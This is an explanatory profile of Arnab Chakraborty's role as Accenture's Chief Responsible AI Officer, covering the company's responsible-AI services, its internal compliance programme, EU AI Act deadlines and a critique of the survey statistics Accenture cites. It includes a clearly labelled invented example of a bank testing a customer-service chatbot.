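# Arnab Chakraborty as Accenture's Chief Responsible AI Officer

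## What is the post, and how did Chakraborty come to hold it?

Arnab Chakraborty is the Chief Responsible AI Officer of Accenture, a consulting and technology services company that works mostly for large businesses and governments. Accenture created the title in May 2024, and Chakraborty is the first to hold it. Chakraborty leads the services that Accenture sells to companies that want to control the risks of their AI systems, and oversees the AI rules that Accenture's own staff must follow.

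Accenture employs about 779,000 people and has more than 9,000 clients, according to its *360° Value Report 2025* (2025). It advises clients on strategy, builds and runs technology, and operates business functions for them. Much of this work uses other companies' products. In fiscal 2025, Accenture earned 60% of its revenue from work with its ten largest technology partners. Its interest in AI is therefore largely in getting clients to adopt it, and clients who are too nervous to use a new system buy less.

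The company's definition of responsible AI reflects that commercial interest. *From compliance to confidence*, a 2024 Accenture report that Chakraborty co-wrote, defines the term as taking deliberate steps to design, deploy and use AI so that it creates value and earns trust, while guarding against the risks. Those risks are mostly ones that arise in ordinary business use. The report's opening examples are a chatbot that gave a customer wrong advice and made its owner liable, an employee who exposed confidential company data by using ChatGPT, and an algorithm that wrongly flagged thousands of people for fraud.

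Companies had used AI to make predictions and sort data for years before 2023. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content, changed who could use the technology. Chakraborty told HFS Research, an analyst firm, that generative AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that millions of people already had access to it. He ranked its tendency to give wrong answers confidently as the top risk. The European Union, meanwhile, was completing its AI Act, which sets duties for the providers and users of AI systems according to the risk involved.

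Accenture announced a $3 billion investment in its data and AI practice in June 2023, according to the Swiss business school IMD. In that fiscal year, roughly 30 of its people were working on a handful of generative AI projects; by May 2024, the company counted more than 1,000 such projects for clients. Chakraborty told HFS Research that few of those clients were getting past the pilot stage, and he blamed much of this on missing safeguards and governance. Accenture sells governance services, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the diagnosis does explain why the company came to treat responsible AI as something to sell.

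### From data work to responsible AI

Chakraborty studied mechanical engineering and industrial management in India, worked as a consultant at KPMG Consulting in the early 2000s and then spent several years at Hewlett-Packard. He joined Accenture in November 2012, according to GovCon Wire. There he led data and AI work for Austria, Switzerland and Germany, and later moved to the United States, where he set up the data and AI practice in Silicon Valley and led the North American business, according to his University of Notre Dame speaker biography for the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*. These jobs involved building and selling data systems, and the published biographies list none in law, audit or compliance.

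Chakraborty argued publicly for AI governance well before generative AI made it urgent. In Fortune, he called for governance frameworks tied to a company's values, with clear accountability, and for close work with regulators (Chakraborty, 2021). His reasoning was as much commercial as ethical, since he saw this as the only way to scale AI.

By November 2023 Chakraborty was running responsible AI for the whole company. A biography from the following February, the Asian American Business Roundtable's *Arnab Chakraborty* (2024), lists him as Global Responsible AI Lead and a senior managing director. This fits what he told HFS Research, which introduced him as the new officer: Accenture had asked him seven or eight months earlier to take on the role and build it out "as a business focus". The May 2024 announcement therefore raised an existing job to officer rank, although the press release alone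 could easily have given the impression that the job was new.

### The announcement of 14 May 2024

The headline of the release was about clients, and the line beneath it announced the appointment. Accenture (2024) presented the new post as part of a wider expansion of its responsible AI business, which it described under four headings.

The largest was advice and technical work. Accenture would help companies write policies, principles and standards for AI, then put them into practice through risk assessments, testing frameworks and continuing checks, including for compliance with new laws such as the EU AI Act. It would also introduce managed services, in which it would keep monitoring a client's AI systems and controls after the initial project ended and help the client keep up with changing rules. Regulation continues after a consulting project ends, so a monitoring contract can bring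 in income for as long as the client uses the system.

Third, Accenture promised to invest in its own capacity to test generative AI and to handle compliance, regulation and security, and to expand that capacity with help from its technology partners. Fourth, it promised training through "responsible AI academies" for its own staff and for clients, up to their top executives and boards of directors. It did not specify a sum of money, staffing target or timetable for any of this.

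Soon afterward, in August 2024, Accenture and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a platform meant to help client companies adopt AI at scale with controls in place. In Amazon's release, Chakraborty described the accompanying services as "end-to-end", beginning with setting up a client's AI governance.

Accenture also said it would extend its research partnerships with Stanford University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the World Economic Forum. Chakraborty had already helped shape the Forum's AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments and researchers that began in June 2023, and had taken part in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. The research and the services are closely connected. Accenture and Stanford wrote a questionnaire, which Accenture put to 1,000 companies between January and March 2024, before the appointment. *From compliance to confidence* draws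 on the results and ends with five priorities that match what Accenture sells. In the press release, Chakraborty also argued for the new services by citing a research finding that only 2% of companies had fully operationalized responsible AI, meaning that they had turned written principles into processes, tests and controls for the systems they run.

### The programme inside Accenture

Julie Sweet, Accenture's chair and chief executive, made a different argument in the release. She said "We do this for ourselves" and presented the company's own experience as the example that clients could follow.

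Accenture dates its commitments to 2017, when it first wrote the responsible use of AI into its Code of Business Ethics. In 2022 it started a company-wide programme in which staff first list where the company uses AI and what each system is for. Without such a list, nobody can check whether the company is following the code. Staff then assess each system's risk, act to reduce it, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

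Accenture's case study of the programme lists seven principles: human by design (identifying and managing the effects on people), fairness, transparency, safety, accountability, legal compliance with privacy and security, and sustainability. Under these principles, the company set up a governance structure and a multidisciplinary team, reviewed the relevant regulation, and built procedures for screening and assessing uses of AI. It wrote standards for buying AI so that systems built by outside suppliers are also reviewed. It also placed controls inside its technology and processes, and developed tools for testing. The last stage is quality assurance and checks on systems after deployment.

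Rating risk took the most preparation, or at least Accenture stresses it most. In *From compliance to confidence*, the company says it spent considerable time at the outset defining which uses count as higher-risk, in line with the EU AI Act. It also reports that over the previous year it had screened thousands of uses and completed detailed assessments. The programme is older than the rush into generative AI. Chakraborty told HFS Research that it started with traditional AI, and that adding the concerns raised by generative AI to its existing principles, assessments and tests was the lighter part of the work.

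According to the case study, Accenture required ethics and compliance training on AI for the 30,000 people most directly involved with the technology, about 4% of the 742,000 it employed in May 2024. Everyone else could take more general courses.

All of this comes from Accenture, which gives a rough number of uses screened and a number of people trained. It doesn't say how many uses reviewers rejected or sent back, or what monitoring has caught. Outsiders can see that the programme's steps follow a sensible order and that it was already two years old when Chakraborty received the officer title, but it is much harder for them to judge how well it works.

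### Where the post sits

Chakraborty described the position to HFS Research as "directly sponsored" by Sweet and within the Data and AI practice, the part of Accenture that sells this kind of work to clients. A sponsor in a large company gives a project support and standing, so Sweet may not be his direct manager, and the interview does not identify whom he reports to. The title did not put him in charge of AI across Accenture, which had named Lan Guan Chief AI Officer in late 2023.

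Most descriptions of Chakraborty's duties emphasise work with clients and other outside organisations. The biography in Leaders Magazine's *Responsible AI*, an interview from April 2025, lists his responsibilities in the field as strategy, capabilities, dealings with clients' top executives, relations with technology companies and research partnerships. It does not mention internal compliance, but in *From compliance to confidence* Accenture writes that it appointed its chief responsible AI officer to oversee the internal compliance programme, with the chief executive and the general counsel as sponsors. The programme has a steering committee, which Chakraborty oversees jointly with the chief technology officer, the general counsel and the head of data and AI. Accenture also reports regularly to its board's audit committee.

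The two sets of duties conflict somewhat. Someone who has introduced controls at a company of Accenture's size knows which ones staff will use, and that knowledge is useful to clients. But the internal programme is also the main example Accenture uses to sell its services, and the person who oversees it belongs to the practice that profits when it looks good. Many companies keep compliance officers outside the units that earn revenue for this reason. The general counsel's part in the programme may provide some of the missing independence. The general counsel also runs Accenture's enterprise risk management, the company-wide process for identifying and handling major risks, and reports directly to Sweet.

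Accenture is more reserved about the post in its shareholder filings than in its publicity. In its proxy statement of December 2025, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, Accenture (2025) states that the audit committee hears about AI risks and the responsible AI programme from "management" at least once a year, but it does not name an officer. In the preceding section, on cybersecurity, it states that the committee receives reports at least twice a year and names the chief information security officer among those who deliver them. Chakraborty may well brief the directors, but the filing does not commit Accenture to having the holder of his post do so.

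These documents also do not establish whether Chakraborty can stop an internal system or a client project on his own decision, or who prevails when members of the steering committee disagree. His budget and staff size are also unclear. AIM Research's *Accenture Appoints Arnab Chakraborty as Chief Responsible AI Officer* quotes him on leading "our exceptional team" when he was appointed, but the quote does not give the team's size. The $3 billion Accenture announced in 2023 was for data and AI as a whole, and the company's announcements do not break out a share for responsible AI.

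In September 2026, Accenture agreed to evaluate the AI developer Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership, so the operational lead for at least some of Accenture's most prominent work on AI risk sits outside Chakraborty's part of the company.

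Chakraborty appears to still hold the title. Lichtenberg (2025) used it in *Accenture exec gets real on transformation*, a Fortune report published that December, and in July 2026 Accenture's web page on responsible AI, *Make responsible AI pervasive and systematic in the enterprise*, listed him under it as "Our leader". The page is weak evidence on its own because Accenture had not revised it for some time. It still included a forecast for 2024 and described the EU's rules as proposals. A more recent speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Arnab Chakraborty*, was also online in July 2026. It lists the same title and a second one, co-chief executive of Accenture's data and AI joint venture with the Australian telecommunications company Telstra, and describes him as based in Melbourne after a recent move from Chicago. How he divides his time between the two jobs is not public.

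## What does Chakraborty tell companies to do about generative AI and regulation?

In an interview with HFS Research, Chakraborty began his advice to clients with three risks. The first is that language models produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones, so nothing in the wording signals an error to customers, and they trust the company less once they discover it. The second is bias in the large amounts of public internet data used to train the models, which can lead a company to discriminate against legally protected groups. The third, which he puts under security, includes attacks on the system, infringement of intellectual property and leaks of private data.

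Most of the companies he meets already have principles and policies that cover these risks. He calls some of this material "paperwork" and offers five steps for turning it into practice.

### The five steps

Chakraborty tells companies to start by writing their own standards, without waiting for legislation. A company should draw on its values, its code of conduct and the norms of its industry to write a policy that its staff can apply to any AI system. He says Accenture wrote its AI policy and standards before the draft of the EU AI Act came out. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Accenture's code of ethics dates from 2017, but its company-wide compliance programme began only in 2022, so his claim fits the principles better than the procedures that enforce them.

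The second step is to find out what AI the company has, including AI from suppliers. Chakraborty suggests simply asking. If the question gets five different answers, the company doesn't know well enough what AI it has. Staff then rate the risk of each system, which gives the company an inventory showing which systems to examine most closely.

Third, the company tests its systems for bias, explainability, transparency and the other risks before deploying them. Chakraborty insists that a questionnaire isn't enough and that testing needs a framework and software tools. A test can catch faults that developers don't know about and so wouldn't report in a questionnaire. The results help the company decide whether the system is ready.

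The fourth step is to watch the system after launch for drift, a change over time in the data it receives or in how well it performs. Staff can compare live data with test results from before launch. When they see drift, they should correct that particular fault.

The fifth step covers a system's effects on the workforce, carbon emissions, security and privacy, which Chakraborty says organisations often miss. He wants companies to address these effects from the design stage, so listing them fifth is a little misleading. A company that leaves privacy until after monitoring has begun may already have leaked data.

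David Cushman, the interviewer, objected that this was a lot to ask of a company that didn't yet know whether its pilot was worth anything. Chakraborty answered that most clients still run a good deal of older AI, such as systems that predict or classify, and can build the process around those systems first. They then extend their principles, risk ratings and tests to cover generative AI, and put a few generative pilots through the process. They use what they learn to handle the hundreds of uses that follow over the next 6 to 12 months. This is sensible advice for a bank or an insurer that has used predictive models for years, but a company whose first AI system is a chatbot would have to build everything at once.

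### An invented example: a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank in the EU wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and fees. The bank buys access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt or build on, and connects it to its product documents. It has used older AI to detect card fraud for years, so it already has a risk-rating form and a testing team. The bank and its figures are invented.

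The bank first adds three rules to its standards. The assistant may explain products but not recommend them, must hand complaints to a person, and must tell customers they are talking to AI. The third rule is also a legal duty in the EU, where since 2 August 2026 chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin. The duty applies whatever the system's risk class, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

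When the bank draws up its inventory, it discovers that the marketing department already uses the same model to draft letters. It lists the two uses separately, each with an owner, a purpose and the data involved, and rates the assistant as medium risk. That rating holds only while the assistant only answers questions. If the bank later uses it to score loan applicants, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists that use as high-risk. The bank could then also take on the duties of a provider. It is already a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, whether or not it built the model. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that provider duties pass to deployers who use a bought-in system for a high-risk purpose.

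The testing team asks the assistant 1,000 questions in the wording of native speakers and 1,000 in the wording of people who learned the language as adults. The assistant gets 30 wrong in the first set and 60 in the second. The team also tries to make it reveal other customers' details, and fails. To reduce the errors, the team makes the assistant more cautious with wording it can't easily interpret. Wrong answers in the second set fall to 30, but the assistant now passes 100 more of those questions to a human, and those customers have to wait.

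After launch, staff check 500 conversations a week. In the fourth month the bank raises its overdraft fee, someone forgets to update one of the documents, and wrong answers about fees climb from 3% to 8%. The bank sends all fee questions to its call centre, corrects the document, repeats the tests and then lets the assistant answer fee questions again. It would need the same checks if the supplier updated the model, because an update could change the assistant's answers even if the bank had changed nothing.

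The bank has been working on the fifth step since the design stage. It has worked out which call-centre tasks will shrink and what retraining staff need, asked the supplier about energy use, and removed account numbers from the text it sends to the model.

### Decisions the steps leave open

Whether the bank's assistant is now fair depends on the definition of fairness, because both groups get wrong answers at the same rate but one waits for a human more often. In a video conversation that Accenture published, Chakraborty said there are "50 different definitions of what fairness can mean" and that the subject comes up in all his conversations with top executives. He asked Cathy Li, then head of data and AI at the World Economic Forum, about the problem, and she called it probably the most difficult question to address. She suggested going case by case, with industry-specific guidelines, since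 market research data, for instance, has to reflect the particular group under study. The bank still has to choose a definition, and the five steps don't cover who should choose it or whether to ask the customers concerned.

They don't set thresholds either. Thirty wrong answers in a thousand may be tolerable for questions about opening hours and unacceptable for questions about fees. They also don't cover what happens if the testing team wants another month and the head of customer service wants to launch on Monday. Accenture's public account of its own programme has the same gap.

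Chakraborty and Li signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's playbook *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), the fullest guidance on such questions that carries his name. It recommends that companies separate the teams that deliver AI from the teams that check it, and keep the power to authorise a system apart from record-keeping and other critical functions. This nearly answers the question, but the playbook does not give the checkers a veto. In one of its model cases, the telecommunications group e& (formerly Etisalat), a steering committee offers business units advice, risk reviews and a route for escalating problems, but the units can presumably ignore the advice.

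### The platform and the playbook

Accenture sells software that follows Chakraborty's five steps in order. Its platform with Amazon Web Services, announced on 22 August 2024, has five offerings: governance and principles, risk assessment, testing, monitoring, and wider effects on the workforce, sustainability, privacy and security (Accenture, 2024). Clients can see their AI assets in one place, assess how ready they are, and screen their uses of AI for risk against benchmark data from several industries.

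The companies tuned the platform for systems that run on Amazon's cloud, so a bank that keeps its fraud model on its own servers may still need a separate way to complete its inventory. The announcement describes what Accenture planned to offer, but it includes no named client or test results and so gives little evidence of how well the platform works.

The playbook is free and broader. A working group of the Forum's AI Governance Alliance released it in September 2025, with Accenture as "knowledge partner". Two of its three lead authors worked for Accenture, and one of its ten case studies describes an Accenture product for coordinating AI agents. It follows a 2024 framework for policymakers and regulators, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*. Li told Chakraborty that the framework examined gaps in existing regulation, the governance problems of different groups and the changing needs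 of the technology.

The playbook's nine "plays" fall into three groups. The first covers strategy: a long-term plan for responsible AI, sound data governance, and processes that survive changes in technology and law. The second covers appointing AI governance leaders, fitting risk management to the company's circumstances, and being open about its practices and incidents. The third covers responsible design, technology for monitoring and control, and staff training. Each play also lists actions for governments, on the reasoning that companies can't solve problems such as conflicting laws alone.

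Much of this restates the five steps, but some of it is more specific than anything in the interview. To address false answers, the risk Chakraborty ranks first, the World Economic Forum suggests confidence scores, warnings about limitations and a less authoritative tone. It prefers tests written for a company's own use of AI over generic benchmarks. It also tells companies to define types of incident in advance and set thresholds for internal reviews and outside reports, which would have helped the bank in its fourth month.

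The case studies also offer some support for building on existing programmes and controls. Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, built its AI governance on its earlier privacy programme, and the software company Workday mapped its existing controls to a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Neither case study includes a measured result.

### Model makers or deployers

The bank's executives might reasonably ask why they should answer for the mistakes of a model they didn't build. Chakraborty raised this with Li in the Accenture video, since most executives in his company's survey thought that foundation model providers alone should deal with the risks of generative AI. Li disagreed, arguing that a general-purpose model is most useful once a company has trained it on its own data in a secure environment. At that point the maker is no longer solely responsible, so the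 company needs its own safeguards.

Her argument is strong where the deployer's choices cause the harm. The bank chose the documents, the permitted topics and when a human takes over, and the supplier couldn't have known about the new overdraft fee. The argument is weaker for faults that come with the model, such as bias from its training data, which the bank can detect but may have little ability to remove. Li's phrase "not solely" allows for this by leaving the maker with a share of the responsibility.

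How responsibility should be divided between a company and its AI supplier remains unsettled. The World Economic Forum says this uncertainty deters companies from setting up governance, and asks governments to define when responsibility passes from one company to another in the AI supply chain. The EU AI Act already places duties on both suppliers and the companies that use their systems. Li's position is therefore the safer one for a bank to plan around, whatever terms it negotiates with its supplier.

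### Writing the rules before the law does

Chakraborty told HFS Research that companies should take "a self-regulation angle", writing their own policies first and then using their experience in "influencing and informing" what policymakers do. Li also advises companies to engage early with policymakers, and to use pilots and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Chakraborty told her that the private sector has to let governments know what works and what doesn't, and mentioned that he had addressed the US Senate.

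That was on 1 November 2023, at a session on the workforce in a series of AI forums hosted by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. A later biography in Leaders Magazine wrongly dates it to 2024. Accenture's written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), does not carry Chakraborty's name and is mostly about jobs. Accenture had divided customer service work into 13 tasks and concluded that people would go on doing four of them, while AI could fully automate four and help people with the other five. It also identified five new tasks. The company said a human must stay in the loop because conversational AI sometimes gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

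Accenture closed with four requests:

- policies that foster innovation while reducing the biggest risks
- significant investment in research and development
- a workforce with the skills to build AI and work alongside it
- a national data policy

None of them describes a rule that a company would have to follow. Accenture called for urgent government action, arguing that a lack of public trust would slow the growth of AI, but it left the senators to decide almost entirely what that action should be. According to the HR Policy Association, an employers' group that includes Accenture, Chakraborty spoke about using AI to automate and standardise reports of customer calls. Union leaders at the same session pressed for negotiated agreements to protect workers.

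The main objection to self-regulation is that companies help shape the rules by which regulators will judge them. When the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in November 2025, Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, called it "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", as quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The playbook partly supports the objection. It says governments can avoid unnecessary regulation where enough companies show that they manage their risks well, which makes a company's internal rules an argument for having fewer laws. Accenture also has a commercial stake, since complicated rules bring it compliance work and burdensome ones may discourage clients from using AI.

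Li replies that governments can't tailor their rules to an industry they don't understand. The EU's experience partly supports this, because lawmakers set a date for the high-risk duties and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready in time. Lawmakers can also refuse to relax the rules. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for systems whose providers judge them exempt from the high-risk class, but Parliament and the Council rejected the change, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, another law firm's summary.

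This is a good case for consulting companies, along with unions and consumer groups, but it doesn't show that a company's own rules can replace law. The World Economic Forum acknowledges this in the playbook that Chakraborty introduced, saying that voluntary commitments are insufficient on their own and that there is limited public evidence that they lead to implementation. It also urges governments to deter companies from using policy trials to capture the regulator.

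### The EU timetable and the value of preparing early

By June 2022, Accenture was urging companies to prepare for AI regulation and treat compliance as a competitive advantage, in *From AI compliance to competitive advantage* (2022). The EU AI Act was then still a proposal. It became law in August 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed several of its dates. The dates below come from Cooley and Goodwin.

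| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
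| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that began preparing for the high-risk rules in June 2022 will have started almost five and a half years before most of them apply. It also had to work without the finished technical standards that would show how to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed the rules partly so that companies would have these standards first. Companies that prepared early may have to redo some of their tests and paperwork once the standards arrive. Some of their staff training may also have gone further than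 the law now requires. The Act used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since July it has only required them to take measures to support it.

But the work isn't wasted if the duties stay much the same. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mostly given itself more time. She is criticizing the changes, because she considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, but her view is reassuring for a company that has already started to meet those demands. Both law firms tell clients to keep preparing, though they sell compliance advice, as Accenture does.

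Chakraborty went further in Leaders Magazine, saying that companies which build in responsible AI from the start have "fewer regulatory headaches down the line", and that this is known "with certainty". He didn't compare them with companies that waited, and those that waited on high-risk systems have so far missed no deadline. His advice is better supported for the cheap early steps, such as taking an inventory. The invented bank needed its inventory by August 2026 to be sure that every chatbot it ran carried a notice, while the high-risk duties on scoring loan applicants won't apply until December 2027.

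## How strong is the evidence for the gap between principles and practice?

Chakraborty relies heavily on two figures to argue for acting now. In April 2025 he told Leaders Magazine that 96% of leaders agree managing AI risk should be a top priority, while only 2% of organizations have fully operationalized responsible AI. He had cited both figures in an interview published in July 2024, HFS Research's *Only 2% of firms are ready to scale GenAI* (2024), and said they were answers to two questions in research from about six months earlier.

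The 96% and 2% figures come from two separate surveys. *Reinvention in the age of generative AI* (Azagury, Ashraf and colleagues, 2024), an Accenture report, takes the 96% from a survey of top executives in October 2023 and the 2% from an "AI CEO survey" in August and September 2023. In the report, 96% is the share of organizations that support some level of government regulation of AI. Accenture gave the figure the same meaning in its written statement to the US Senate in November 2023. No known published survey found that 96% of leaders called AI risk a priority. Accenture may have asked that question without publishing the result, but it seems more likely that the meaning changed as people repeated the number.

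The two meanings are quite different. An executive can favour "some level" of regulation without spending anything to manage the company's own risks, and may like the idea mainly because it would bind competitors. A 2025 survey by the consulting firm BCG did ask about priorities, and 70% of respondents said responsible AI was a strategic priority or a regular topic at senior leadership meetings. BCG surveyed a different sample, but its figure is well below 96%.

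The 2% figure has a clearer origin, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is the share of companies that "self-identified" as having fully operationalized responsible AI, and the notes to the report give neither the exact question nor the number of respondents. Accenture left out that the figure was self-reported when it announced Chakraborty's appointment, as did Amazon when it introduced the two companies' platform.

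Another 31% of companies expected to reach that point within 18 months, or by about March 2025. Chakraborty was still quoting the 2% figure after that date.

### The survey with Stanford

The survey of 1,000 companies that Accenture ran with Stanford is better evidence, because its questions and scoring rules are public. The fieldwork took place in February and March 2024, according to *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). An outside firm recruited respondents through LinkedIn and other channels and gave them an incentive to take part. Most were top executives with some knowledge of their company's decisions on responsible AI. The researchers excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million and those that neither named a relevant AI risk nor expected AI regulation within five years.

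Each company has two scores from 0 to 100. For organizational maturity, respondents answered questions on subjects such as board sponsorship, risk management, procurement and training. Each answer was worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the researchers averaged the points. For operational maturity, the researchers scored individual measures, such as tests for harmful behaviour or an incident log, giving each 100 points if the company required it for all its relevant AI systems and 0 otherwise.

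Each score corresponds to one of five levels: Initial (up to 12.5), Assessing (up to 37.5), Determined (up to 62.5), Managed (up to 87.5) and Optimized (above 87.5). Nine percent of companies reached the top organizational level, 0.8% (eight companies) reached the top operational level, and none reached both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero.

Accenture sorts the same companies into four stages in *From compliance to confidence*. It puts 72% of them in the upper two stages for organizational maturity, but just under 7% in those stages for operational maturity.

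The "less than 1%" in that report is the same 0.8%. It doesn't update the 2%, because companies rated themselves for the older figure, while the newer one was calculated from answers about separate measures. The World Economic Forum gives less than 1% for organizations in general, although the Accenture surveys with a published revenue floor cover only large companies.

### How the scoring affects the headline

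Suppose a company has 12 relevant measures and 5 of them are fully in place. Its operational score is 500 divided by 12, or 41.7, which puts it at level 3. The other seven measures add nothing, whether the company has ignored them or is halfway through introducing them. To reach the top level, it needs 11 of the 12 fully in place, because 10 would give it only 83.3.

The organizational score, by contrast, gives credit for partial progress. The table shows how invented companies would fare if the operational score also gave partial credit, with 75 points for a measure a company is still rolling out.

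| State of the 12 measures | Score under the actual rule | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 being rolled out | 0 (level 1) | 75 (level 4) |
| 5 fully in place, 7 being rolled out | 41.7 (level 3) | 85.4 (level 4) |
| 7 fully in place, 5 being rolled out | 58.3 (level 3) | 89.6 (level 5) |
| 11 fully in place, 1 not applied | 91.7 (level 5) | 91.7 (level 5) |

Some of the gap between 9% and 0.8% may therefore come from the arithmetic. The paper doesn't include the individual answers needed to work out how much.

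The strict rule is defensible, since a chatbot filter that a company has only planned doesn't protect current customers. The organizational scale is also harsher in some respects. A governance model in full operation earns 75 points, and only one that also extends to the company's partners earns 100. But the top levels of the two scales therefore measure different kinds of achievement, so the difference between the scores is a poor measure of how far practice lags behind principles.

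The scoring also makes companies look better than they are, because the researchers asked only about measures for risks that the respondent had picked as relevant, an average of 4.4 out of 13. A company that overlooks a risk loses no points for failing to control it. Operational scores were slightly lower at companies that named more risks, by about 0.65 points for each additional risk. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a longer list of risks is harder to manage. Companies that look harder for risks may also be more candid about their controls.

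### Does regulation go with lower maturity?

The paper reports that companies more exposed to AI regulation had lower scores of both kinds, and suggests this may reflect how complex the work is. The finding would be awkward for Chakraborty, who presents regulation as a reason to build these programmes, but the reported relationship may be backwards.

The questionnaire asked whether the company expected to be subject to AI regulation, with answers coded 1 for "already", 2 for within three years, 3 for within five years, 4 for "no" and 5 for "unsure". In the regression, operational maturity fell by 2.3 points and organizational maturity by 2.1 for each step up this scale. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the researchers used the numbers as printed, a higher number means less exposure to regulation, so companies with more exposure tended to be more mature.

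The other published results suggest that nobody reversed the five-point scale. A regression line of this type always passes through the averages of both variables, so the average answer can be calculated from the published tables. It is about 2.3. Accenture reports that 77% of the companies were already regulated or expected to be within five years. With the printed numbering, an average of 2.3 is easily consistent with that figure. With a reversed scale, the average would have to be above 2.5 even in the most extreme case.

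Accenture also interprets the same survey in the opposite way. It says companies in countries such as Singapore and India are ahead, probably helped by policy and regulation there.

Neither version establishes a cause. Banks and insurers had compliance departments long before they had AI, which could explain both their exposure to regulation and their better controls. A company with a mature programme is also more likely to know which laws apply to it. To show whether regulation improves or hinders controls, researchers would need to follow similar companies before and after a law took effect in only some of their countries.

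### Who companies think should handle the risks

Chakraborty told Cathy Li that 80% of executives would leave generative AI risks to the model makers, while Reuel and colleagues report 88%. He may have been rounding loosely or using another count. The two published accounts of the survey also differ from each other. The paper reports that 72% of companies see employees and end users as critical to spotting and reducing risks, while Accenture reports 92%.

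Either percentage is a large majority, and the statement's wording matters more than the eight-point difference. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that model developers, rather than the organizations using the models, "will be responsible" for mitigating all the associated risks. Some may have been predicting what the law would require, and others saying what they thought was fair. The paper's figures imply that at least 60% agreed both with this and with the statement that employees and end users will play a pivotal role. Respondents seem more likely to have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable than to have settled on leaving the work to developers.

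### The claims about revenue and stalled pilots

Accenture's business case includes an 18% rise in AI-related revenue for a company that becomes a "pioneer", its name for the top stage. The figure is the average of what respondents expected. None of their companies had reached that stage overall, so none could have observed the effect. The questionnaire printed with the Stanford paper doesn't contain a question about this revenue increase.

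Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024) draws on a follow-up survey, conducted in September and October 2024, of 1,009 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. It repeats the 18% estimate, and most of the other benefits it reports are also expectations: 64% anticipated a strong effect on how often they win contracts, and 70% expected strong improvements in product quality. The actual results it cites are only weakly linked to responsible AI. Accenture says its own compliance programme contributed to an 800% rise in its generative AI revenue in fiscal 2024, but demand for generative AI was rising rapidly that year anyway.

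Chakraborty's claim that pilots fail to scale partly because governance is missing is more plausible, but there is little evidence for it. When his interviewer at HFS Research took the 2% as the share of enterprises equipped to scale generative AI, he replied "That's exactly right", although the survey had asked about responsible AI.

Some evidence supports Chakraborty. In the Stanford survey, 43% of companies ranked the risks of generative AI among their top three barriers to using it, compared with 31% for talent and 27% for budget. In the follow-up, 74% of the companies that flagged AI risks had paused at least one project in the past year. Fear of a risk can delay a launch, but neither result shows that the companies lacked governance or that those with more of it scaled faster. A pause may simply mean that a company's controls had worked.

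Accenture's own later research emphasizes other barriers. *Making Reinvention Real with Gen AI* (Azagury, Guan and colleagues) calls talent "perhaps the biggest barrier" and also lists poor data, unchanged processes and weak sponsorship from the top. In its surveys, 36% of executives said they had scaled generative AI solutions. The surveys differ, but if 36% can scale while around 2% have fully operationalized responsible AI, companies can scale without fully operationalizing it. Accenture's *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale into Productivity* (2026) reports that only one in ten British organizations had scaled AI successfully or built it into core operations, and points to the organizational change that safe, large-scale use requires.

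### A market measured by its sellers

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's respondents described their own companies, that some probably gave the answer that sounded best, and that people who agree to take a survey on responsible AI may differ from those who don't. They advise caution in applying the results more widely.

Exaggeration by respondents would make companies look more mature than they are, so it can't explain the low operational scores. If anything, the true scores are lower. Stanford's involvement also adds some credibility, since three of the seven authors were based there, including one of the two lead authors. Publishing the questionnaire also allowed outsiders to find the problems with the scoring and the regulation result.

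Accenture's commercial interest probably shows more in the choice of which number to repeat than in the data. In the same survey, 76% of companies said they had fully operationalized their governance model, up from 31% two years earlier. Chakraborty could have quoted that figure as accurately as the 2%, and it would have given a very different picture. In the follow-up, Accenture recommends a platform approach and names the product it sells with Amazon as one way to get it.

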